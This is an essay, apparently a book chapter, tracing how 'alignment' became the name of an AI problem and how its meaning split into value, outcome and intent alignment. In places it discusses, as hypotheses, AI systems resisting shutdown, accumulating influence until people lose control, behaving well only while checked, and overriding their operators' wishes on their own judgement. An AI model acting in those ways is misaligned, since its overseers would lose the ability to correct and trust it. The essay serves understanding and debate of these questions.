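Agency theory is more likely to have influenced AI research, since Shapiro and Shachter used it in their 2002 paper on value alignment. The fullest comparison is in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), by the computer scientist Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar and economist Hadfield. The paper compares the reward function a designer writes for an AI system to the contract an employer writes for a worker.

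A complete contract would state the worker's reward for every action in every possible situation, and would align the worker perfectly with the employer. Nobody can write one, because people can't think of everything, drafting takes time, and a court can't enforce a term that depends on something it can't check. Sometimes the parties also leave a gap deliberately because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart in AI for each of these reasons. A designer may fail to imagine a situation, run out of time, want something that no known technique can teach, or plan to revise the reward after a trial. They conclude that misspecified rewards are a normal part of the work, not just a result of poor engineering.

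Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Someone later puts a vase in its path. The robot is rewarded only for carrying boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A human worker paid by the box walks round the vase, even though her contract doesn't mention vases. She knows that her employer might charge her for it or dismiss her, and she would feel bad about breaking it. They describe these expectations as implied terms, which law and custom add to every contract.

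The designer cannot solve this by adding the missing terms, because the list, like the contract, could never be complete. If the boxes contain supplies for an emergency ward, perhaps the worker should let the vase break, but perhaps not if the vase is sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose, as a conjecture, AI systems that can predict what a community would condemn, whatever its norms, and count predicted condemnation against an action. This would help with the vase, but a system that predicted condemnation accurately in a cruel or corrupt community would learn to be cruel or corrupt.

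One result from economics applies to AI almost unchanged. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed agents with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. If a university pays lecturers for each published paper, they will spend less time on teaching, so the university may do better with a weaker incentive for papers, even though it can count them accurately. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw the same lesson for AI, where improving performance on what people can measure may make the rest worse. The argument applies to any agent that responds to rewards and has limited time or resources, whether or not it is a person.

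Another result is that a subordinate who expects the boss to overrule him has less reason to find things out, so a boss who stays ignorant can sometimes get better work from him. The designers of a very capable AI system might face a similar trade-off between keeping enough information to overrule it and getting its best performance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield are more tentative here, because nobody knew whether systems that resist correction would develop.

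### Where the comparison breaks down

LaCroix objects that a human agent has their own interests, whereas an AI system has only the objectives people gave it. This objection applies to the ice-cream model. If the seller were a machine, it would not tire, and it would be averse to the risk of a wet summer only if someone had designed it that way. Without the seller's dislike of effort and risk, the conflict in the model disappears, because the owner can set the machine to maximise takings and keep all of them herself.

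That would solve the problem if takings were what she wanted, as the model assumes. But a machine told to maximise takings might pester children or park across a fire exit, which a human seller would probably avoid without being told. In the contract model, the only difficulty is the agent's reluctance, but with AI the greater difficulty is often describing the goal.

The losses can also differ in size. The seller in the model produces half the surplus he could have, but both parties are still better off than if they had never met. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, gives general conditions under which maximising a fixed and incomplete measure of what people want makes them worse off without limit. One condition is that the things people care about compete for the same resources.

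For example, suppose someone has 10 units to divide between *x* and *y*, and values the result at log *x* + log *y*. An even split is worth about 3.2. A system told to maximise only *x* takes units away from *y*. At 9 and 1 the result is worth 2.2, and at 9.99 and 0.01 it is worth −2.3. As *y* approaches zero, the value falls without limit while the system's score keeps improving. The dissertation's remedies include revising the objective as the work goes on and making the system uncertain about what its principal wants, which gives it a reason to ask.

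Contracts also depend on penalties. Most agency models assume that a court will enforce the contract, and a worker who breaks it can lose money, a job or a reputation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield admit that these external penalties are hard to transfer to AI. They think an internal penalty might transfer better, since people also feel shame and guilt when they imagine how others would judge them. They suggest that a designer could perhaps build a similar response into an AI.

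In 2019, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about what economics can predict about AI. Christiano had described a future in which AI systems pursue proxies and seek influence until people lose control. Hanson replied that this was an agency problem, and that the large literature on such problems gives no reason to expect anything so extreme. Economists measure an agent's advantage by its "rents", meaning what it gets beyond the minimum needed to make it do the job, and those rents are usually modest. Christiano did not think his scenario needed unusual rents, because the systems could collect ordinary ones for years and then use the accumulated wealth and influence against people's interests. Agency theory can be used to estimate how much an agent can extract, but it is little help in predicting what the agent will later do with it.

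Hanson's argument is also weak because most agency models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent and just cannot see which one he takes. People who fear AI accidents fear actions that nobody thought of. These models leave out such actions, so the absence of accidents in them is no evidence about whether AI accidents will happen. Economists have also written very few models in which the agent is cleverer than the principal, because companies are usually at least as shrewd as the people they hire or sell to. Finally, a small change in a model's assumptions about the agent's knowledge or the noise can produce a quite different best contract.

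Defenders of the comparison reply that an interest need not be a feeling or a desire that existed before the job. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that as soon as a system's reward function differs from what people want, each side is trying to do well by its own standard, even if the other does worse as a result, and that the theory requires nothing more. LaCroix's objection is therefore much weaker, though the wage and the ice-cream seller's tired legs remain irrelevant.

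On enforcement, defenders reply that the "contract" with an AI system is a metaphor for setting its motives, so the system enforces it by acting on them. This is fair if the developers have managed to set those motives, but it makes mistakes in the contract more serious, because a system that faithfully enforces a bad contract repeats the failure of Wiener's bottle factory. Others add that people would soon stop using AI systems they couldn't hold to an agreement. That depends on people noticing the breach in time and still being able to stop, and Wiener doubted both.

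The defenders' best answer is that real employers are often unaware of what their employees might do, and economists would have had every reason to model this if it regularly led to disaster. Anyone who thinks AI is different should explain why its surprises would be worse. One explanation is that an employee who finds a harmful shortcut is limited by one person's time, skill and fear of arrest, while every copy of an AI system might be able to use the same shortcut at once.

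## How "alignment" became the name of an AI problem

Before 2014, the people who worried most about very capable AI usually called what they wanted "Friendly AI". The name came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, which later renamed itself MIRI. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined it as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He thought such systems might quickly improve themselves far past the human level, so he ruled out any method that relied on a system having limited intelligence or believing something false. Such a method might work very well for a while and then fail completely.

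Yudkowsky used "Friendly", with a capital F, as a technical term for outward behaviour that a person would roughly call friendly. He warned that he didn't mean a machine with a copy of the human instinct for friendship, and he spent a long chapter arguing that an AI would not be selfish or rebellious just because people often are. In one of his examples, the inhabitants of an imaginary planet fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both factions really want fewer accidents, so a perfectly Friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and send the cars there. He also imagined a "truly perfect" Friendly AI that would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was.

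The ordinary word "friendly" includes none of this. It describes a temperament, and a friendly dog can still knock over a toddler. Someone who saw the name without the definition could easily think the institute wanted to build machines with warm feelings, which is close to the opposite of what Yudkowsky had written.

### A proof about users and machines

At about the same time, Daniel Shapiro was working at Stanford on the more modest problem of when a person could sensibly hand a task to a machine. He had a master's degree in AI, according to SERC's short biography *Daniel Shapiro*, and was working on a doctorate in management science and engineering.

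*User-Agent Value Alignment* (Shapiro and Shachter, 2002) contains the first known technical use of "value alignment" for AI. Shapiro and Shachter presented it at a spring symposium of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). It appears in the contents list of AAAI's *Safe Learning Agents* alongside papers on cars that adapt safely to their drivers and on how primates learn without getting hurt.

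Shapiro and Shachter started from the principal-agent problem, which they described as "delegation in the absence of trust", with the user as the principal and the machine as the agent. They also considered a complication that economists mostly leave out, the lack of "a common problem frame". The owner of an ice-cream van and the man she hires share a frame because both know what takings are. A passenger in a self-driving car cares about being late and feeling sick, while the car measures speed and distance. She can't reward the car for keeping her from feeling sick if nothing it senses corresponds to that feeling.

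Shapiro and Gervasio (2003), in *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents*, explain how the solution works. Let *a* be the machine's action, *f* the features of the situation that count towards its reward, and *U* how good the result is for the user. In simplified notation:

1. The designers arrange things so that the machine can affect the user only through *f*. Anyone who knows *f* then learns nothing more about the user's welfare from hearing which action the machine took: E[*U* | *f*, *a*] = E[*U* | *f*], where E means the expected, or average, value. Shapiro and Gervasio call this structural alignment.
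2. The designers ask the user how good each situation would be and set the machine's reward to the answer: *R*(*f*) = E[*U* | *f*].
3. For every action, the expected reward now equals the user's expected utility: E[*R* | *a*] = E[*U* | *a*]. A machine that picks the action with the highest expected reward also picks the one that is best for the user. They call this functional alignment.

The first step is the hard one, and the proof is constructive, meaning that it shows how to make the condition hold. Designers can add sensors whose readings represent what the user cares about. If they can't think of good ones, they can let *f* be everything the machine senses and does. The action is then part of *f*, so the condition holds automatically. Alignment in this sense is therefore possible for any user and any machine.

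It may also take far too much work to be practical. Shapiro's simulated car had six possible actions. With ten yes-or-no sensors, the user would have to assess 6,144 combinations of readings and action for a single moment, and nearly 38 million for two moments in a row. Shapiro and Gervasio admitted that the job could become very large without good stand-ins, and said they were looking for ways to reduce it.

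One of their experiments shows what can happen when a reward leaves something out, although they used it to make a different point. They gave the same driving program four different rewards and let each version learn on a simulated freeway. The "goldfish driver" had an imaginary fishbowl as luggage, so it lost reward whenever it changed speed or lane. It learned to avoid manoeuvres, but it also followed the car in front more closely than the safe driver did, because a driver who resists braking tends to creep forward. Its reward didn't count following distance, even though tailgating leads to sudden stops, which would disturb a real fishbowl.

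The proof guarantees that an aligned agent will do everything it can to maximise human utility, and people can know this before they let it loose. But the proof assumes that the designers can learn the user's utility by asking her. If she misjudges what she wants, or nobody asks about the fish, the agent will pursue the wrong utilities. Wiener's difficulty, that people may fail to state the purpose they really have, therefore still arises when the designers interview the user. The proof also covers only one user at a time. And some of the safety in the experiments came from the driving program, which allowed only certain manoeuvres, so even a "reckless driver" rewarded for near misses could not simply ram the car in front.

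In March 2004 AAAI held another symposium at Stanford, on how people interact with autonomous systems over long periods. *The 2004 AAAI Spring Symposium Series* (Cañamero, Dodds, Greenwald and colleagues, 2004) records an unresolved debate about autopilots. Some participants wanted people to guide the machine because designers can't foresee everything, while others thought people should leave it alone because it did the job better. Only about 15% of the research presented involved a system that had interacted with any user for at least a month.

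One paper at this symposium argued that people were not using autonomous systems because they feared the risks, and that the underlying problem was communication, since a machine needed a better representation of its user's interests. The paper offered a method for "aligning agent held objective functions with human utility", and so building agents that "provably act in their users' best interests". Its argument and vocabulary are so close to those of Shapiro's earlier work that it very probably came from the same project.

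By 2004, a few researchers had a proof, a method and the verb "align", and they were applying them to cars and autopilots, not to superintelligence. Hardly anyone took up the work, and a later count found 18 citations of the 2002 paper.

### Stuart Russell before and after the word

On 28 February 2014 the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed Stuart Russell, who taught at Berkeley and had co-written the standard AI textbook, about the risks of AI. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) describes the problem under the heading "Defining value". Nobody knew how to write a utility function that would never lead a machine to unacceptable decisions. Training the machine with rewards would not solve this, because somebody would still have to define when it had earned one. The only available model for bringing up an intelligent system to behave tolerably among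 people was child-rearing, which was far from perfect.

Russell thought researchers lacked a technical framework for such questions, and he suggested that about a dozen of them spend a week or two in seclusion developing one. He also discussed verification, saying that a powerful enough theorem-proving program might examine the design of a very intelligent agent and determine whether it was safe, though experts disagreed about whether anyone could state formally what "safe" required. The notes do not contain the word "alignment".

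It appears nine months later in *Of Myths and Moonshine* (Russell, 2014), dated 14 November. Edge.org had published a conversation called "The Myth of AI", which, according to MIRI, was framed partly as a discussion of points from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Russell complained that many contributors were answering bad arguments, such as the idea that a machine would spontaneously develop evil intent, and ignoring better ones.

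Russell began with Szilard, who thought of the chain reaction the day after Rutherford had dismissed atomic power. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had suggested that, for AI, the gap between dismissal and breakthrough might be centuries, and Russell replied that such gaps could sometimes be hours. One story can't show that AI will arrive quickly, since experts have also correctly dismissed many things. But Russell thought a convincing argument for "a more-than-infinitesimal possibility" of disaster was enough to justify concern.

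He went on to say that the danger lay in "the ability to make high-quality decisions", not in machines becoming conscious. Quality here means expected utility. Suppose an action has a 90% chance of a result worth 10 and a 10% chance of a result worth −50. Its expected utility is 9 − 5 = 4, so a system that maximizes expected utility would choose a certain 5 instead. A better decision-maker finds actions with higher expected utility, according to whatever utility function its designers have given it.

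Russell's first difficulty was that this function might not be "perfectly aligned with the values of the human race", since those values are hard to pin down. His second was that a sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, whatever its task, because both help with the task. The controller of Wiener's bottle factory, for example, can't make more bottles once somebody has switched it off. This also answers Arthur Samuel, who had insisted that machines have no will of their own. Russell's machine doesn't need one, because it protects itself only to do what its designers told it to do.

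Either difficulty would be much less serious alone. People could correct a badly chosen goal if the machine did not resist correction, and its resistance would matter less if the goal were right. Russell's claim about self-preservation depends on the system being able to plan around its own shutdown, which even a strong chess program does not need to do.

### What happens to the things nobody mentioned

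Russell then gave a more mathematical reason to expect trouble. When a system's objective depends on only *k* of the *n* variables in a situation, the system will often push the other variables to extreme values, and people may care about one of those variables. He compared this with King Midas and the genie in the lamp.

In an example with *n* = 2 and *k* = 1, a village divides ten fields into *x* fields for food and *y* for firewood, so that *x* + *y* = 10. Neither is much use without the other, so the villagers value the result at *x* times *y*, but they tell a system to maximise *x*.

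| Food *x* (the system's score) | Firewood *y* | Value to the villagers | Lost since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 25 | |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 21 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The system chooses (10, 0), which is worth nothing, although (5, 5) was available and worth 25. It leaves no fields for firewood because every field of trees could be growing food.

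The last column shows how the villagers fare. With a weak system that could convert only one field, they would lose 1 out of 25 and might not notice. They would lose more with each further field than with the one before, while the system's score kept rising. People who tested the weak system and found it harmless would have learned very little about a stronger one with the same objective.

The villagers could add a rule that at least two fields must stay wooded. The system would then choose (8, 2), worth 16, which is better but keeps only the minimum number of wooded fields. They would also have to know about the need for firewood in advance, just as the father in "The Monkey's Paw" would have had to think of his son.

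Including *y* in the objective doesn't necessarily help either. If the villagers tell the system to maximise *x* + *wy*, with some weight *w* on firewood, it will plant only food when *w* is below 1 and only trees when *w* is above 1. At exactly 1 every division scores 10, so the objective doesn't favour the good one. The villagers need an objective with the right form as well as the right variables.

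Russell's qualification "often" matters. The system strips the woods because wood competes with food for land. It would have no reason to touch trees on a hillside where nothing else could grow. But a very capable system might find uses for the hillside, and then more things would compete with its goal than its designers had supposed.

### "Provably aligned with human values"

Russell thought regulating basic research was neither feasible nor sensible. He instead wanted AI researchers to change their goal from building pure intelligence to building intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". In the next sentence, he wrote that they would have to solve "the value alignment problem" even for fairly unintelligent systems that work around people.

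Proof is an odd remedy for the difficulty he had just described, because it requires an exact statement of what is to be proved, and he had said that human values are at best very difficult to pin down. When somebody reposted the essay on an online forum, one reader objected that "human being" has no more of a mathematical definition than "baldness", and that people disagree with one another, so no machine could be aligned with them all. Another replied that it could serve some combination of their values reasonably well unless these conflicted badly. That seems right, but somebody would have to choose the combination, and they could not prove which one is fair.

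The word "provably" makes more sense if it applies to only part of the problem. Shapiro and Shachter had proved that a machine would serve a user's utility if its designers could find out what that utility was. Such a proof is useful, but it would leave open whether the designers had identified the utility correctly, which was what worried Russell.

Russell ended by comparing alignment to containment in nuclear fusion. Fusion researchers have to hold an extremely hot gas away from the walls of the reactor, because if it touches them it cools and the reaction stops. They treat containment as part of their subject, not as something to add after the reactor is built. Russell thought there was cause for optimism if AI researchers came to see alignment as an intrinsic part of AI.

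But a fusion reactor without containment produces no power, so its builders can't neglect containment. A badly aligned AI system may still work impressively and sell well. For example, the recommender that keeps people glued to their phones is a commercial success. AI researchers would therefore have to choose to take alignment seriously, at least until something went badly wrong.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom directed at Oxford, posted the main passages of Russell's essay on its website and told readers that he was describing the institute's own position.

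### Why MIRI wanted a duller word

MIRI was then writing its first technical research agenda, and the drafts switched from "Friendly AI" to "aligned AI". The date range for the switch comes from Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI. The agenda was published as *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, with Nate Soares as lead author. In 2017 MIRI replaced it with a version that kept "aligning" in the title, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*.

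According to one account from MIRI's side, "Friendly AI research" was always supposed to cover the whole technical problem of making powerful systems safe and "aimable", but the name made it sound as if the only problem was giving them the right values. The institute therefore wanted a more generic word.

Bostrom called the narrower task the value-loading problem. *Superintelligence* had made it familiar that year, and *Superintelligence 20*, a reading guide to the book, sums it up as the question of how to cause an AI to pursue your goals. People might write the values out by hand, breed programs by artificial selection until some had the right values, or train a system with rewards.

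MIRI was also interested in questions that remain even when the values are not in dispute. Copying a set of files, for example, involves hardly any moral philosophy, but a laboratory that wants a system to do it still has to make sure that the system does nothing else and will accept being stopped halfway if someone has picked the wrong files. "Aligned" is at least a possible word for a system that does this, whereas "friendly" would be a strange one.

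An introduction for newcomers later explained the choice by comparing AI to a rocket, which engineers have to point somewhere once they have built it. "Alignment" was meant to suggest pointing an AI in a direction. The introduction described "control problem" as too adversarial, as if the rocket were already heading the wrong way and people had to wrestle with it. It called "AI safety" too weak, because engineers have no separate theory of bridge safety and simply consider a bridge that falls down a bad bridge. Russell made the same point about fusion, but the bridge is a better example because it can stand for years before its faults show.

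A reader of Russell's essay also made a commercial case for the word, suggesting that MIRI talk about "value alignment" or "goal alignment" to attract business. A firm whose trading program rewrote its own code would want to know that the program's goal was still to make the firm money. It might pay an institute that worked on preserving goals, but probably not one that worked on friendliness. "Friendly AI" implied concern for people in general, which the more neutral "alignment" did not, since a trading program can be perfectly aligned with its owners while ruining everyone else.

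Bensinger also explained why MIRI did not adopt Russell's phrase. The institute feared that people would mistake value learning, in which a machine works out what people value, for the whole problem. In everyday speech, "values" are also something people have, and Yudkowsky had been using the word specifically for humanity's true preferences, so "goals" or "preferences" seemed more neutral when describing machines.

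The separation probably took longer than this suggests. Early drafts of the newcomers' introduction gave "value alignment theory" and "AI alignment theory" as two names for the same field. Later drafts used "AI alignment" for the whole field and gave "value alignment problem" as Russell's name for its main part, matching an AI's preferences to those of humans. So people close to MIRI kept using the phrase with "value" for some time after the institute had supposedly decided against it. MIRI and Russell also had different ideas of what "alignment" should cover, which later caused considerable confusion.

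### Who named the problem?

The dated evidence from 2014 fits into a few lines.

| Date | Evidence | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | GiveWell's notes of its interview with Russell | "Defining value" |
| 23 October | MIRI's draft agenda, as dated by Bensinger | "Friendly AI" |
| 14 November | Russell's essay | "value alignment problem" |
| 18 November | MIRI's post on the Edge conversation | Bears on timing only |
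| 20 November | MIRI's draft agenda, as dated by Bensinger | "aligned AI" |

The simplest explanation is that MIRI took the word from the essay. Its staff were following the Edge conversation, and the drafts changed during the four weeks when the essay appeared. In a later history of the term, a forum commenter gave roughly the same account, writing that Bensinger picked up the phrase from the essay and Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015.

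Bensinger recalls that Russell suggested the term to MIRI before anyone had used it publicly, which would rule out the essay as the source. The dates aren't enough to show which account is right. The essay appeared later than most of the contributions on Edge, so MIRI's staff may not have read it by the time of MIRI's post of 18 November. Another recollection from MIRI's side is that the institute "coordinated with" Russell to introduce the term, which sounds more like a joint decision. Someone else remembers Yudkowsky asking on Facebook for a good name for the field. These could all be partly true of a conversation that went on for some months.

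A participant in the same forum discussion as Bensinger reported that Russell denied coining the name, but it isn't clear which name Russell meant. He may have meant "AI alignment", the term MIRI preferred, in which case he could still have been the first person in that circle to write "value alignment problem". Another participant recalled that Yudkowsky credited Russell with naming the value alignment problem and thought the shorter term derived from it.

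The essay's wording is only weak evidence that the term was already in use. Russell wrote "*the* value alignment problem" without defining it, as people do with a familiar expression. But he had written "aligned with human values" in the previous sentence, so readers could work out what he meant, and he may just have been shortening his own phrase.

Soares and Yudkowsky put forward another candidate, their 2014 paper "Corrigibility". In online notes to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they wrote that it had "introduced the term 'AI alignment problem'". The paper, which they wrote with Benya Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong and presented at an AAAI workshop in January 2015, is about AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down. Their claim is compatible with Bensinger's story, since one person can suggest a word in conversation and others can be the first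 to print it. It is harder to reconcile with the view of a forum participant who named the research agenda as the first MIRI paper to use the term. The two papers date from within a few months of each other, and Soares was the lead author of both. MIRI keeps a public page of superseded versions of its papers, so someone could probably use it to settle which came first.

GiveWell's staff compiled the notes of the February interview and chose the wording, so Russell may have said "aligned" even though the word isn't in them. But the staff did record several of the terms he used, including Bostrom's "paperclip argument". If "value alignment problem" had already been his settled name for the subject, it would probably appear in the notes under "Defining value".

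The documents establish only that Shapiro and Shachter put "value alignment" in a title in 2002, that Russell used the phrase in print in November 2014, and that MIRI put "aligning" in the title of its agenda at about the same time. The dates of the drafts are slightly less certain, because they rest on Bensinger's report of what he found in them. The accounts of Russell suggesting the word to MIRI, and of why MIRI liked it, come from the memories of people who were there. They had no obvious reason to give away credit they could have kept, which counts in favour of the story.

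MIRI's ideas had also reached Russell. The 2009 edition of his textbook cited Yudkowsky and discussed Friendly AI by name, so Russell knew about the problem MIRI was working on, and MIRI's old name for it, well before he offered a new one. Who named the problem is therefore a smaller question than who thought of it, which takes much longer to answer.

No document yet links the 2002 paper to the 2014 essay. The resemblance is strong, especially between agents that "provably act in their users' best interests" and intelligence "provably aligned with human values". Shapiro worked in Palo Alto, about an hour from Russell in Berkeley, and people in Russell's field attended AAAI's symposia. But anyone who thinks of a machine as having a utility function and of people as having values needs a verb for making the function fit the values, and economists and managers had talked of aligning interests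 for decades. MIRI's own earlier drafts had used "aligned with" in passing, apparently without anyone thinking the word special. Russell may have read the paper and forgotten it, or he may never have seen it.

Shapiro and Shachter said they took the principal-agent problem from economics. They may have taken "alignment" from there too. This is a guess, but a reasonable one, since one of them was a doctoral student in a department of management science.

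### How the short form won

Between 2016 and 2020, the name spread beyond the institute that had adopted it. According to the forum commenter's history, the researcher Paul Christiano was using "AI alignment" in 2016 but still preferred "AI control", and some time in the next two years he changed his blog's title from "AI Control" to "AI Alignment". Rohin Shah started a newsletter under the new name in April 2018, and the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, opened that July. In April 2020, Wikipedia's editors changed "motivation control" to "alignment". Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* came out that October.

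The commenter concluded that nearly every current use of "AI alignment" descends at least partly from MIRI's. This is plausible, since the people who spread the term were in close touch with the institute. A similar claim about "value alignment" is less certain, because academics could have taken that term directly from Russell. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a Berkeley dissertation, describes "a value alignment problem" between principals and a machine with faulty incentives, almost exactly as Shapiro and Shachter had framed it. In 2026 LaCroix still treated "the value alignment problem" as the proper name and "AI alignment" as an occasional alternative.

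Russell himself never settled on the word "alignment". He later wrote of "robustly beneficial" and then "provably beneficial" AI, and he titled his 2019 book on the subject *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*.

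## Values, intentions or outcomes: how the meaning divided

Russell, Yudkowsky and Christiano all worked on "alignment", but they meant different things by it. Russell's sense concerned the objective a machine pursues, Yudkowsky's the outcome when people run it, and Christiano's what the machine is trying to do. A machine that is aligned in one sense is usually aligned in the others, so people could easily share the word without noticing that they disagreed. But some machines are aligned in one sense and not another, and the difference affects which research counts as work on the problem.

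### Three definitions

In another essay for Edge, Russell wrote that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". AI researchers had worked hard on programs that maximise whatever function somebody gives them, and had treated a bad function as somebody else's mistake. Bostrom's paperclip-making system might invent incredible technologies, but Russell thought its decisions would still be "just plain dumb".

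Value alignment in Russell's sense is therefore a relation between a machine's utility function and human values. A brilliant planner and a hopeless one with the same utility function are equally aligned. He didn't require a perfect match. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he called "provably aligned" a deliberately provocative phrase and accepted that a machine might miss some "bits and pieces left in the corners". But it had to get the basics right, unlike a household robot that cooks the cat because the children are hungry and the fridge is empty.

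Yudkowsky's definition is much broader. *AI alignment* (Yudkowsky, 2015), an article on the explanatory website Arbital, described the subject as how to develop sufficiently advanced AI systems "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". He left "advanced" and "good" as placeholders for ideas that people were still debating. He also included in the subject the debate over how quickly an AI might gain capability, which concerns forecasting rather than anyone's goals. He was defining a field of research, but the obvious way to apply his definition to a single system is to call the system aligned if running it produces good outcomes. Bensinger later called this "outcome alignment".

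Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, wrote that an AI *A* is aligned with an operator *H* when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He compared *A* to a human assistant. An assistant who learns everything about *H* will make fewer mistakes but will not be any more aligned, because alignment in this sense is about motives, not knowledge or skill.

Suppose *A* buys apples because it thinks *H* likes them, when *H* prefers oranges. Christiano would still call *A* aligned, because it is trying to do what *H* wants, even though it is mistaken about what that is. He admitted that his definition was extremely imprecise, partly because nobody knows exactly what it means for a machine to "try". A machine's motives need not match the objective its developers trained it on. Similarly, evolution selected people for reproductive fitness, but most people don't try to have as many descendants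 as possible. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano called his sense "intent alignment".

### The same machine, judged three ways

Suppose a hospital uses a very capable AI system to order its medicines, and a manager is the system's operator. The table shows how each definition applies to four versions of this system.

| What the system does | Value alignment | Outcome alignment | Intent alignment |
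|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to keep the wards supplied but forecasts badly, and one runs out of insulin | Aligned | Not aligned | Aligned |
| Would rather spend the budget on computers for itself, but orders the right drugs because staff check every order | Not aligned | Aligned while the checks work | Not aligned |
| Helps a corrupt manager buy opioids to sell on the street | Not aligned | Not aligned | Aligned with the manager |
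| Sends spare vaccine to a clinic with an outbreak, though nobody asked it to | Aligned | Aligned | Aligned only if the manager would want this |

The bad forecaster counts as aligned in Russell's sense because its mistake is about facts. If it stocked the children's ward with pleasant-tasting syrups that didn't work, because it thought children cared more about taste than about getting better, its objective would be wrong and it would no longer be aligned in that sense. It would still be aligned in Christiano's sense, provided it was honestly trying to do what the manager wanted.

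The system that wants computers for itself is the most awkward case for the broad definition. It does no harm while staff check its orders, but under that definition it could become misaligned without changing if the person who checks them fell ill. Christiano excluded techniques such as putting an AI "in a really secure box". Yudkowsky's wording covers them, though he probably wouldn't have recommended them, since he listed a "nonadversarial principle" among those he favoured. In a later online exchange, one participant thought it odd to call an AI aligned if it might want to murder everyone but couldn't get away with it. Someone replied that this sounded like "a lot of political alliances". In the political sense, Churchill and Stalin were aligned against Hitler, though neither trusted the other.

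The example of the corrupt manager shows that an aligned system can still be unsafe. In slides for a talk, Russell listed under "Misuse" the possibility that a system's goals are aligned with those of "a nefarious subgroup", and noted that synthetic biology and nuclear fission raise the same issue. So he too could call this system aligned with the manager, although in 2014 he had asked for alignment with the values of the human race. Economists have since distinguished "direct alignment", in which a system pursues its operator's goals regardless of the effect on other people, from "social alignment", in which it also takes those people into account.

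Whether giving away the vaccine counts as aligned depends on how what people ask for differs from what they want. The manager might be delighted, but if she wanted to keep the vaccine for her own patients, a system aligned with her in Christiano's sense would leave it in the fridge, or at least ask her first. Russell's principle, in 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, is that a machine's only purpose is to realise human preferences, and the people at the clinic have preferences too. But a system that gives away a hospital's property whenever it judges this best would alarm many people, even if its judgement was good.

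### Who should own the word?

The computer engineer Wei Dai objected to Christiano's definition, arguing that MIRI had used "alignment" in a broader sense first. Dai thought MIRI had adopted the term as an exact synonym for "Friendly AI", which had included finding out what people really value. With both senses in use, someone told that alignment was the most urgent problem could easily misunderstand which problem was meant.

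Dai also thought the narrow definition made some urgent problems look less important by classifying them as problems of "competence" rather than alignment. An AI that was trying to help might still corrupt people's values. It might give them so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up, or invent entertainments they couldn't resist. It might also answer their philosophical questions with wrong but extremely persuasive arguments.

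Rohin Shah, who ran the alignment newsletter, defended the narrow sense as a useful way to divide the work. Researchers could first build an AI that was trying to do what people want, and then make it competent enough to succeed. Shah thought such an AI would be much less likely to cause human extinction, and would readily see that it should help people understand their values and avoid drastic, irreversible actions in the meantime. Dai replied that whether an action is reversible depends on what you value. Felling an old wood is reversible for someone who wants timber and can replant, but not for someone who loves that wood. An AI that knew very little about what people value might find almost any action irreversible by some standard it couldn't rule out.

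Christiano's main objection to the broad definition was that it covers nearly everything. An AI that predicts the world more accurately will probably produce better outcomes, so research on prediction would count as alignment research. So would much of AI ethics, and work on making an AI better at politics so it doesn't accidentally start a war. Most people in AI think their work helps AI turn out well. If the term includes all of that work, a funder or a student can't use it to tell which problem someone is working on.

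The two also argued about the history. Christiano pointed out that MIRI's 2014 agenda had called a system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals", which is close to his own sense. Soares (2017), by then MIRI's director, likewise spoke of aligning AI "with operators' goals". Christiano at first thought the Arbital page was later than his own use of the word, because he saw no date on it and the Internet Archive had no copy from before late 2017. Dai had a screenshot of an edit from January 2017, and Christiano accepted that the page was older. Dai had also found a funding document by Christiano, *AI alignment topics*, that defined AI alignment more broadly than Christiano's 2018 definition, as building systems which "robustly advance human interests".

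So Dai was right that a broad sense came first, though MIRI's staff had used narrower ones too. Christiano had some reason to be confused. He was happy with the term "AI control" until 2017, when Bensinger suggested "AI alignment" in a long email discussion. Christiano took it as a name for what Bostrom called the second principal-agent problem, between developers and the AI they build, though he later thought he had misunderstood what Bensinger meant. The participants considered a compromise in which alignment would also include ways of limiting the damage from an AI that was trying to do the wrong thing, such as the checks on the hospital's orders.

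Bensinger blamed the split on a failure to coordinate. By his account, Russell, and later Christiano, had "a different vision" of what the word should mean, and MIRI failed to sort this out with Russell. Bensinger gave up on a uniform meaning and asked people to say "intent alignment" or "outcome alignment" when the difference mattered. But he thought that if the broad sense had no name, somebody should invent one, because a precise technical concept is at best a loose proxy for what people want. Researchers who pursued only the proxy could achieve it and still get a bad outcome.

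Christiano conceded that he shouldn't have used a definition to suggest which problems were urgent. He still thought intent alignment mattered more, and gave rough figures. He put the chance of AI far beyond human level within twenty years of subjective time at more than one in three, and guessed that in those cases failures of alignment would destroy about 20% of the future's value:

1/3 × 20% ≈ 6.7%, or about 0.3% for each of the twenty years

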